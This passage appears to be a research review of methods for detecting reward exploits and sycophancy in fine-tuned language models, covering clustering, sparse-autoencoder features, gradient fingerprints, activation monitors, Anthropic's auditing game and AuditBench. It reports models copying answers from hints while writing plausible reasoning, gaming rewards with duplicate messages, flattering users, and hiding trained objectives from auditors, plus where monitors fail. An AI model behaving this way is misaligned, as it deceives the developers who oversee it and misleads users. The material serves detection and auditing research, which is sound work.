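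In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared the choices of reward models and LLM judges with those of people. The models preferred the version with more structure, such as lists, 89.5% of the time. People mostly did too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases. For vague answers and unnecessary jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority in more than half of cases. High reward for lists is therefore weaker evidence of an exploit than high reward for vagueness, but lists are much easier to count.

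An easy check is to break the counts down by type of prompt. If lists become more common in recipes and assembly instructions, the model may be laying out its answers better. If a question about the boiling point of water now also gets five bullet points, the formatting no longer depends on what the user needs.

Removing a formatting exploit can also create one that is harder to see. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026), a length penalty shortened a model's answers as intended but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. A developer who tracked only length would have considered the penalty a success.

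### Why agreement can leave the clusters unchanged

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures sycophancy as the average of a function $g(x, y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. Length and the fixed wording of a template reply depend only on $y$. The prompt may state the user's view or only imply it, as in "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?"

In an invented example, 2,000 users ask a model to choose between options A and B. Half say they favour A and half say they favour B. The model agrees with 55% of each group before fine-tuning and 90% afterwards.

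| Users | Answers choosing A, before | Answers choosing A, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 who favour A | 550 | 900 |
| 1,000 who favour B | 450 | 100 |
| All 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The model chooses A exactly half the time in both versions. If one cluster contains the A answers and another contains the B answers, neither cluster grows, and $z$ is zero for both. Phrase counts and topic shares also stay the same if the model words its choices as it did before.

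Wang and colleagues' formula for template collapse describes this change exactly. The total variety of the choices, $H(Z)$, stays at 1 bit, while the information that the choice gives about the user's side, $I(X;Z)$, rises from 0.007 to 0.53 bits. Under template collapse, $I(X;Z)$ falls, whereas here the answers depend too much on the prompt, or on the wrong part of it.

Real users are rarely split so evenly, and clustering can mislead when they aren't. If 80% of users favoured A, the same rise in agreement would increase the share of answers choosing A from 53% to 74%. The cluster of those answers would grow, but its label would suggest that the model had become biased towards A rather than more sycophantic.

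### Three ways to reveal it

In a pair of **mirrored prompts**, two users with opposing views ask the same question. A model with a consistent position agrees with only one of them, while a sycophantic model agrees with both. If the two answers in each pair were independent, the model in the example would agree with both users in 30% of pairs before fine-tuning and 81% after.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) ran this test on 1,591 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, each told from both sides. A model given a deliberately sycophantic persona cleared both narrators in 998 (63%) of the conflicts. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because favouring both sides requires inconsistent moral judgments. But the model can give only two verdicts,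 so it may also clear both people when neither did anything wrong.

This method depends more than the other two on guessing the problem in advance. Someone has to suspect that the user's opinion affects the answer, then write pairs of prompts that differ only in that opinion. The same pairs would not reveal that a model gives worse advice to users who make spelling mistakes.

A variant compares the same question with and without the user's claim. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) does this with multiple-choice questions, using the probability of each option read directly from the model. Suppose the model gives the correct option C a probability of 0.6 and the wrong option B 0.1. After the user adds "I think the answer is B", the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. The lead of C over B has fallen from log(0.6/0.1) = 1.8 to log(0.4/0.3)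 = 0.3. The claim had a large influence, but counting changed answers would miss it because the model's answer is still C.

**Clustering the prompt and answer together** requires a less specific suspicion, only that something has changed in how answers relate to prompts. In the example, the group "user favours A, model chooses A" grows from 550 to 900, with a $z$ of about 11.5. If the questions covered many subjects, ordinary embeddings would again group the pairs by subject. An LLM could first summarise how each answer relates to what the user said, leaving out the subject. The number of summaries reading "supports the user's view" would then rise from 1,100 to 1,800, with a $z$ of about 25. This method seems the most promising of the three for discovering something new, but it is largely untested on sycophancy.

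**Measuring how features of the prompt predict features of the answer** is more systematic. The developer lists, say, 50 features of prompts and 50 of answers, and calculates how strongly each prompt feature correlates with each answer feature before and after fine-tuning. In the example, the correlation between the user's side and the model's choice rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Testing 2,500 pairs raises the $z$ needed for significance to about 4.3, but this change has a $z$ of about 27. The developer doesn't have to guess which pair matters, but the lists must contain the right features, which a sparse autoencoder could supply.

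The last two methods will also flag many harmless changes, because good answers depend on their prompts. For example, a model that has learned to reply in the user's language shows a strong new correlation between the language of the prompt and the language of the reply.

Subtracting the earlier version's answers from the later version's helps to separate flattery from subject matter, but it isn't enough to detect sycophancy here. If the two versions' answers are independent, about 460 answers switch from B to A and 460 from A to B. Clustering the differences would give two groups of equal size, and resampling the earlier version would give similar groups of about 500 each. The evidence of sycophancy is in the prompts, where about 405 of the 460 users whose answers switched to A had said they favoured A.

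### Agreement may be there before the run

Even the right measurement shows no rise in sycophancy if the earlier version was already sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. In one test, users described their opinions and asked which of two positions the model supported. The figures are the percentage of answers that matched the user's view, so 50% is neutral.

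| Model | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Agreement rose by at least 20 percentage points from the base model to the final one in every case. But a developer who compared only the versions before and after preference training would have found rises of 0, 2.2 and 7.2 points. Across the study's three sycophancy tests, preference training increased the score in four of nine comparisons.

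OLMo 3's agreement rose most in the last training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. So agreement can increase even in a run whose main reward doesn't measure human approval.

How much sycophancy a developer finds also depends on the kind of test. Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested already gave some weight to a claim in the prompt. Abandoning a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every version with further training. In Yang and colleagues' tests, however, base models gave up correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. This may be because the user in the first study only said that the answer seemed wrong, while in the second, an LLM wrote increasingly elaborate rebuttals that eventually included citations. Developers therefore need to test conversations with several turns as well as single questions,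 and should expect the result to depend on how hard the user pushes.

Comparing models with one another has the same limitation as comparing neighbouring stages. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested agreed with and flattered people on average, with no significant trend since 2024. Human answers can serve as an outside reference. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' advice with people's advice on the same personal questions. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60% for people.

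### Flattery leaves wording, agreement may not

Flattery is the part of sycophancy that unsupervised methods are most likely to find, because praise such as "What a brilliant question" is recognisable from the answer alone. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect such praise from the model's text. They also found that they could increase or reduce praise by altering the model's internal activity, with little effect on how often it agreed with false claims. A phrase count that finds no new flattery is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't become more likely to agree with false claims.

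Agreement sometimes has recognisable wording too. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) used prompts in which users gave an opinion and asked "Don't you agree?", and sorted the replies by matching keywords. A count of "I agree" would probably rise in such a test. But if a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model replies that it is 5, the reply contains no such phrase to count.

Telling sycophantic agreement from honest agreement also requires knowing whether the user was right. If every user in the invented example had favoured the correct option, the rise from 55% to 90% would have been a gain in accuracy. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that the two kinds of agreement can look identical in the output. They called agreement sycophantic only if the user's claim was false and the model answered correctly without a suggested answer.

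Fein and colleagues similarly tested each of their five reward models only on questions where it ranked the correct answer first. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activity greatly reduced the length bias. The same treatment failed for sycophancy because it reduced agreement with users whether they were right or wrong.

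Praise is easier to find than agreement, but whether it is excessive again depends on the prompt. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, give the example of a sum that deserves praise when a five-year-old solves it but not when an engineer does. They estimated how much praise each user's contribution deserved and counted only the excess. By this measure, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's responses and 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's contained excessive praise. Claude's rate was 41.9% when users offered moral reasoning and 1.3% when they answered economics questions, so a developer whose test prompts are mostly technical could miss almost all of the excessive praise.

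Warmth can also be mistaken for flattery. *FIGS* (2026) criticises one widely used set of sycophancy scores because warmth counts towards them. A growing cluster of sympathetic replies is not necessarily a sign of sycophancy, since the replies may be giving honest advice kindly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it was sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two accounts of what went wrong, blames too much focus on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

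The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and neither account gives measurements of each change's effect.

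OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

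Neither account mentions a search for unexpected changes in the outputs, so we can only infer what one would have found. Phrase counts would probably have revealed the flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, includes a complaint that the model called users "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". One complaint is little evidence of how often this happened, but if such words had become much more common, they would have ranked high in a comparison with the previous version.

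OpenAI also mentions that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. These behaviours have no fixed wording, so clustering summaries of how the model responded would have been more likely to detect them than counting phrases. If the model also agreed more with users on both sides of a question, only a method that considered the prompt could have shown it.

The choice of prompts would have mattered at least as much as the choice of clustering algorithm. A test set of mathematics and coding questions gives a model few chances to encourage an angry user, and OpenAI admits it had not focused on how many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The conversations in the A/B test would have been a better source of prompts. An A/B test normally assigns users to the two versions at random, so the two groups' prompts should be similar on average.

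It is less certain that a growing cluster would have changed the decision. Testers had already noticed the tone, and a cluster of warmer, more encouraging answers could have looked like the intended improvement, especially when users seemed to like it. But good A/B test results were weak evidence that the new behaviour was good for users, because OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. Reading the conversations in the cluster would have given the testers specific examples to weigh against the ratings.

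## What do interpretability methods find that clustering misses?

Clustering groups answers by their wording and meaning, so it can miss an exploit that leaves the answers looking normal. Interpretability methods have detected some of these exploits, including one where a model copied maths answers from a hint and gave plausible reasoning for them. They have also connected many odd habits of one model to a single cause. But researchers deliberately created the exploits in most of these tests, and a simple check of the output can work just as well when the exploit is obvious.

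Researchers use interpretability methods in two ways. They can run the outputs through a separate "reader" model and label the text with features from that model's sparse autoencoder (SAE). This requires only the text, so it works on any model. Or they can examine the trained model's internal activations, which requires access to its weights but may reveal something that never appears in the text.

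### Labelling outputs with a reader model

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, turn each text into a list of numbers in which every position has a meaning that a person can look up. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the text through a reader model, in their case Llama 3.3 70B.
2. At each token, use an SAE to split the reader's internal activity into 65,536 features.
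3. For each feature, keep its highest activation anywhere in the text.
4. Look up the feature's label, which an LLM has written after seeing ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't.

The result is an SAE embedding. An ordinary embedding can show that two sets of answers differ, but someone has to read the answers to find out how. With an SAE embedding, a program can calculate the share of each model's outputs that contain each feature, subtract one model's shares from the other's, and print the labels of the features with the largest differences.

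Jiang and colleagues compared this with having an LLM propose differences between pairs of answers. An LLM judge then checked how often each proposed property occurred in the two sets. On average, the properties that came from SAE features differed more in frequency, and finding them cost between an eighth and a half as much. A developer saves the most when comparing many models, because they can reuse the embeddings. The LLM that proposed differences was mostly Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a current model might do better.

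One of their comparisons was between LLaVA-Next, a model that handles images as well as text, and Vicuna-7B, the older model from which its language component was fine-tuned. On 1,000 chat prompts, the share of answers containing stray phrases with words such as "nobody" or "everybody" was 8.6 percentage points higher for LLaVA-Next than for Vicuna-7B. A phrase count would probably have found this too. The comparison doesn't show whether the phrases had ever earned reward.

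Ordinary embeddings tend to group answers by subject instead of manner, and SAE embeddings do more to solve this problem. Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 solutions to school maths problems. Ordinary embeddings produced groups about money, time and speed, and counting objects. An embedding model instructed to represent reasoning style gave nearly the same groups. The researchers then clustered the solutions using only the 500 SAE features whose labels were most similar to "step by step reasoning". One cluster contained solutions that used "First" and "Then", another contained solutions that connected steps with "so" and "since", and a third contained direct calculations.

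These style clusters were less distinct than the best subject clusters. When an LLM sorted the solutions using only the cluster descriptions, it put 55% to 75% of them back in the right style cluster, compared with 42% to 98% for the subject clusters. The analyst also has to choose which features to keep. Even a broad choice such as "tone" or "layout", which doesn't name an exploit, requires a guess about where the exploit will show up.

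A search test illustrates why SAE features help. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while SAE embeddings returned a text that kept repeating itself.

The method can only find properties for which the reader's SAE has a feature. Goodfire, which released this SAE, had removed a significant portion of the harmful features, some of which might have helped find exploits. Goodfire's software also accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, far fewer than most agent runs contain.

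### Links between prompts and answers

Comparing the frequencies of features in answers would still miss the sycophancy in the invented example of 2,000 users, because the model chooses option A half the time both before and after fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues have another method that could detect it. They look for pairs of features that tend to occur together, which can include one feature in the prompt and one in the answer. For features $i$ and $j$, the measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

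$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

The normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) of two features is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. In the example, the pair "user favours A" and "answer chooses A" occurs in 550 of 2,000 conversations before fine-tuning and 900 afterwards. Each feature occurs in half of the conversations both before and after, so the NPMI rises from 0.07 to 0.74.

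Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so Jiang and colleagues discard pairs whose labels have similar meanings. This filter might also discard pairs that reveal sycophancy, such as "the user favours A" and "the answer favours A", so a developer looking for sycophancy would have to keep such pairs.

In a sample of 10,000 examples used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open model, the method found that features for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt occurred together with a feature for "hope" in the answer. The answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". An LLM that looked for correlations in the same data did not find this one.

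Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to see what triggered the phrase in the finished model. Tulu-3 used it most when a maths problem had several parts and a named character. Coding questions with those two properties but no maths sometimes triggered it too. A related model from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, never used the phrase. The habit came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the example answers, so Tulu-3 learned the phrase as a template by imitation, not as an exploit that earned reward.

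A count of five-word sequences would have found this phrase easily. What the features added was a list of the circumstances that trigger it.

The features were also better at finding rare patterns. In another test, the researchers hid ten texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The features recovered the correlations, but whether an LLM found them depended on the order of the texts.

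### What changed while a model learned Diplomacy

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a reader model to study reinforcement learning as it happened. They trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. Two training runs produced 6,400 game records, called trajectories. The model improved in only one run. Most of the analysis used 900 trajectories from that run to compare early stages of training with later ones.

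The researchers used Google's Gemma as the reader model, with an SAE of about 262,000 features. They calculated how strongly each feature's activation in the agent's own text correlated with the training step. Single features were often too narrow to be interesting, so an LLM described and rated them, dropped the uninteresting ones and grouped those that captured similar behaviour. One group combined four features, including "empire" and "royal titles", that became more active as the agent began to write like Napoleon.

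For comparison, other LLMs summarised each trajectory and then each batch, and proposed hypotheses about what had changed.

To test a hypothesis, LLM judges read two 250-token extracts, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which was which. They did this with and without seeing the hypothesis. The hypothesis counted as significant if seeing it made the judges significantly more accurate. Three people with expertise in Diplomacy for LLMs also rated whether each hypothesis was helpful.

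| Source of hypotheses | Significant | Experts' helpfulness rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of SAE features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 0.85 |
| Single SAE features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.63 |
| LLM summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0.90 |

The percentages probably overstate the advantage of SAE features. Many of the LLM hypotheses described strategies that unfold over a whole game, which a short extract can rarely show, whereas it can show a royal title. In an additional check, the average gain in accuracy was nearly the same for LLM hypotheses (8.3%) as for SAE features (8.0%). All the examples the paper lists for single features and LLM summaries also have p-values above 0.05, which is hard to reconcile with shares of 45% and 21%.

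The researchers then gave the same task to 32 volunteers, who provided 277 responses on 18 hypotheses. Knowing that the agent increasingly divided the map into "your area" and "my area" raised the volunteers' accuracy by 52%, and knowing about the imperial role-play raised it by 35%. But the hypothesis that the agent had started switching into foreign languages lowered their accuracy by 28%, although it had raised the LLM judges' accuracy by 34%. Several of the extracts the volunteers saw contained no foreign language. Only one of the LLM-generated hypotheses helped.

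Each hypothesis had about 15 responses, so the individual figures are very uncertain. Still, the experts had rated the LLM hypotheses highest, and most of those turned out not to help. Sounding useful is therefore poor evidence that a description of a change will help.

The study also found an exploit through a feature that grew during training. The feature represented duplicate messages, which earned reward without any negotiation. To encourage negotiation, the reward included 0.02 for each message sent during a movement phase, so fifty messages earned as much as the basic reward for capturing a supply centre, a central objective of the game.

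While examining these, the researchers noticed that the agent had also started to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. Two SAE features tracked the two habits, which became more frequent together, and keyword matching confirmed both. The exploit had apparently spread to a similar action, much as mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models spread beyond the personality whose training had rewarded them. A developer who monitored only rewarded actions would have missed the diary entries. But a program that measured the share of near-duplicates could probably have found both habits without an SAE.

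The other training run gave early warning of a different problem. Rewards in the two runs were indistinguishable until batch 9, but a classifier using 20 SAE features could tell the runs apart quite well from batch 6. Most of the signal came from one feature, which represented correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. The model in the failing run never learned to use this tool. Counting calls to the tool might have revealed the same problem, but only if someone had thought to count them.

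### Comparing internal activity before and after training

A developer with access to the weights can look for features inside the model that have become more active since fine-tuning. This works only if each feature means the same thing before and after fine-tuning. When researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each version of the model, the features are numbered arbitrarily, so feature 5 in one SAE need not correspond to feature 5 in the other.

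Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this by training one SAE on the activity of the starting model and all later checkpoints together. The drift of a feature $f$ is the change in its mean activation $\bar a_f$ between the start of training and the last step $T$:

$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

About ten features accounted for most of the change in a small Qwen model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Features for arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps became more active, while features for the objects and units in the problems became less active.

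The model had mostly learned to put its answers in the format the grading program could read. The share of answers in that format rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, and the share that were also correct rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Clustering outputs from before and after training would presumably have detected the new format as well.

Access to the internals also let the researchers take the starting model and increase the features that training had amplified. Without any training, 60.0% of its answers then used the wrapper, and 19.2% were both correct and in the wrapper. So these features are sufficient to cause most of the measured gain. Clustering can't establish that, because it shows only that two things changed together. The increased use of the wrapper seems innocent, since a developer would want it.

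An SAE can also be applied to the reward. *IR³* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs a reward function for the trained model and then splits the score into contributions from separate features. If $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ its direction in the reward function's internal activity, and $w$ the weights that convert this activity into a score, then the reward is approximately

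$$R \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

If a flattery feature had an activation of 2 and each unit added 0.3 to the score, the feature would contribute 0.6. This calculation could help identify a feature that earns reward without improving the answer, provided the reconstructed reward resembles the one the developer used.

### Gradient fingerprints

The clearest evidence that internals can reveal more than text comes from gradient fingerprints, or GRIFT, the method in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. A gradient describes how the model's weights would have to change to make a given answer more probable. Copying an answer and working it out may involve different computations, so their gradients may differ even if the written reasoning looks equally good. The method works as follows:

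1. Choose the five layers of the model whose activity differs most from that of the layer before.
2. Attach small sets of extra weights, called adapters, to those layers.
3. For each prompt and answer, calculate the gradient for the adapters.
4. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves distances, and scale it to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
5. Use k-means to sort the fingerprints into two groups.
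6. Have an expert read the 16 answers nearest each group's centre and decide which group is exploiting the reward.
7. Score every answer by its distance from the two centres.

If $d^-$ is the squared distance to the centre of the exploiting group and $d^+$ the squared distance to the centre of the honest group, the score is

$$S = \frac{e^{-d^-}}{e^{-d^+}+e^{-d^-}}$$

For example, an answer with $d^- = 0.4$ and $d^+ = 1.2$ scores 0.69, so it probably belongs to the exploiting group.

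In the main test, each maths problem contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. During reinforcement learning, the model began to use this hint while still writing out a plausible solution. The researchers replaced the hint with a wrong number to find out which answers relied on it. If the model's answer became wrong, they counted the original as an exploit.

They also clustered ordinary text embeddings of the same answers, which gives a rare direct comparison. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that were correct with the share of real cases that the method flagged. A perfect score is 1.

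| Training step | Gradient fingerprints | Internal activity | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Fingerprints clearly outperformed text until step 20, when all three methods failed. By then the model was exploiting the hint in more than 90% of its answers, and k-means tends to produce groups of more equal size than that. With an exploit in 1% of answers, the split would also be very uneven, so the method would probably miss it too. The choice of algorithm also matters more than the paper suggests when it calls the differences modest. At step 10, HDBSCAN scored 0.57 and k-means scored 0.75.

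The researchers also compared GRIFT with two methods that don't use clustering. One is an LLM judge that reads the reasoning. The other, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at different points and checks how early the model can give the right answer. On logic puzzles, where the exploit was guessing among the options, GRIFT's F1 was about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for the judge. On coding tasks with a leaked hint, the scores were about 0.8 for GRIFT, 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for the judge.

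The gap between GRIFT and the judge partly reflects the choice of models. The judge was a Qwen2.5 model from 2024, while GPT-5.3 stood in for the expert who labelled GRIFT's groups. Even GPT-5.3 overestimated honesty: at one stage of the coding run, it called every sampled answer in the better group honest, although only 59% of that group passed the test with a wrong hint. But GRIFT only requires the expert to identify the better of the two groups, and GPT-5.3 did so consistently.

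The expert doesn't have to know the exploit in advance, so GRIFT could discover a new one. However, k-means always returns two groups, even if every answer is honest, so the expert must allow for neither containing an exploit. Computing the fingerprints is also slow, at a reported 2.8 minutes per answer. A developer might need 20,000 outputs to find an exploit that appears in 0.1% of them, and fingerprinting those one after another would take about 39 days.

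### Monitors that need labelled examples

Other methods train a classifier on internal activity from known cases of exploitation. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with about seven or eight billion parameters, one on ordinary example answers and the other on examples of reward exploitation. They used an SAE to convert each version's internal activity into features, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two versions from those features. As a model generates an answer, the classifier assigns each token a probability of exploitation, and the average across the answer determines how the answer is classified.

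The researchers then tested the monitor on held-out versions of the models, trained on mixtures containing 5% to 90% exploit examples. Measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, the monitor's F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The signal was strongest early in the written reasoning in the Llama model, but grew towards the end in the Qwen model. An early signal could allow a developer to stop an answer before the user sees it.

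It is less certain that the monitor detects exploitation itself. Its two sets of training examples came from different datasets and probably differed in subject and style, so the classifier may have learned some of those differences too. There is also no evidence that it would recognise an exploit unlike those it was trained on.

A small experiment with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model shows when such a monitor is unnecessary. The model had to work out sums such as 25 − 12 − 18, and the grader also accepted the wrong number produced by reading every minus sign as a plus. The model never learned to exploit this flaw by itself. The experimenter then put the wrong number in the prompt, labelled as a previous attempt, demonstrated copying it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the number every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to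 zero.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's labelled internal activity, separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998. This means it scored a random copied answer above a random honest one 99.8% of the time. But checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt separated them perfectly, without access to the model's internals, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. Before the model had written anything, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUC was 0.565, barely better than guessing.

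The experimenter then tried to produce a less obvious exploit by requiring at least four lines of working, which the grader did not check. The model learned to calculate, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%, even though it could have invented the working and copied the number. This was one tiny model on one task, so a larger model might well learn to fake the working.

The experiment's results are compatible with GRIFT's because the two used different kinds of hint. The experiment's hint was wrong, so an answer that matched it was almost certainly copied. In GRIFT's maths test the hint was correct, so honest and copied answers both matched it. Changing the hint would separate them without interpretability methods, but only if the developer already knew where the hint was.

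The methods so far make different demands on the developer:

| Method | Access needed | Labelled examples | Can it find an undescribed exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE embeddings | Outputs only | None | Yes, if the reader's SAE has a suitable feature |
| One SAE for all checkpoints | Weights of every version | None | Possibly, but so far it has found a harmless change of format |
| Gradient fingerprints | Weights | 32 answers | Yes, if the exploit is common and the expert recognises it |
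| Monitors and probes | Weights | Many | Only if it resembles the examples |

### Anthropic's auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al.) tested whether people could uncover an exploit without knowing what to look for. Researchers at Anthropic first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The documents describe 52 biases of reward models, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, numbers with unnecessary decimals, and answers that end by recommending films. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

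The model also began to exploit the other five biases, and even new ones described in a prompt. It had apparently learned to do whatever it had read that reward models favour, which explains many habits that have little else in common.

Four teams that knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. The table shows the total hours a team's members worked before they discovered the invented documents.

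| Team | Access | What led it to the answer | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Odd behaviours, then an SAE feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no SAEs | Clues in the model's replies, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

The researcher in Team 1 entered the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and examined which features became active. One of them was also active on the invented documents, which made up only one in 10,000 of the texts supplied. Team 2 wrote a single prompt listing the strange behaviours it had noticed, and the eighth most active feature led to the same documents. Team 3 started the model's replies with a fake private note about what the model should not mention.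 Some of the model's continuations of the note referred to reward models and the Oxford study, which gave the team search terms.

Team 1's time is not a fair measure of how much SAEs help. The plan was for one team with SAEs, but after one member found the answer in 90 minutes, Anthropic made that person a separate team. The rest of the group needed far longer. Marks and colleagues also found that an ordinary search for texts similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence would have ranked one of the documents 20th.

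SAE features did better than search when the starting point was an example of the behaviour, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate. Searching with an example usually failed, because a recipe like this has little in common with an article about reward models. But when the model processed the recipe, a feature for reward-model biases ranked 18th out of a million.

The researchers found evidence even in conversations unrelated to the biases. They looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary chats. Only 83 features were active there more than 90% of the time, and two of them represented reward-model biases. Clustering outputs could not have found this, because the model had not yet written anything. A similar search might help with cases like the Gemma model that treated its user as a woman without stating this in its outputs, although nobody seems to have tried it.

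The study included a small test of clustering on the training documents. None of the clusters was about the biases when there were 200, but one was when there were 1,000, and an LLM named it accurately. To find a clue, someone would have had to read about 1,000 cluster names instead of about 10,000 documents. The rules did not allow the teams to run similar Claude models on large numbers of prompts, so they could not compare outputs before and after training. That comparison would probably have found the atomic numbers and unwanted chocolate, but not the reason for them.

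The game was also easier than most real cases because the training data described the biases explicitly. When a model learns an exploit through trial and error, there are no such descriptions to find.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar version of Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with a ready-made SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. One of the 20 most active features on the marker for the assistant's turn was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by quoting a country's population or by recommending a film. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical subjects such as chemistry, so an auditor might not have recognized its relevance from its usual label. The researchers did not test whether anyone could have used the feature to discover that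 the model exploited biases.

### AuditBench

The auditing game had only four teams and one model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 sets of tools on 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deference to users or opposition to AI regulation, and most deny it when asked. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the behaviour.

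| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's side of the conversation, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Increasing internal activity associated with honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Other tools that used internal activity sometimes helped, mostly when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, as in the auditing game. On those models, with the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, tools that used internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. So the success of SAEs in the auditing game may depend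 heavily on the model having learned from documents.

Good evidence often did not lead to a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced informative results that the investigator did not use, could not separate from noise, or failed to turn into a correct guess. The volunteers in the Diplomacy study also struggled to use accurate descriptions of SAE features. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same tools.

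AuditBench's three best tools all used a wide range of prompts written by another model. Without those prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. Such prompts could also help a developer who clusters outputs, since a cluster can't grow if none of the prompts trigger the exploit. AuditBench did not test clustering, and none of its tools compared a model with the version from before its training.

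## When does an LLM judge do better than clustering?

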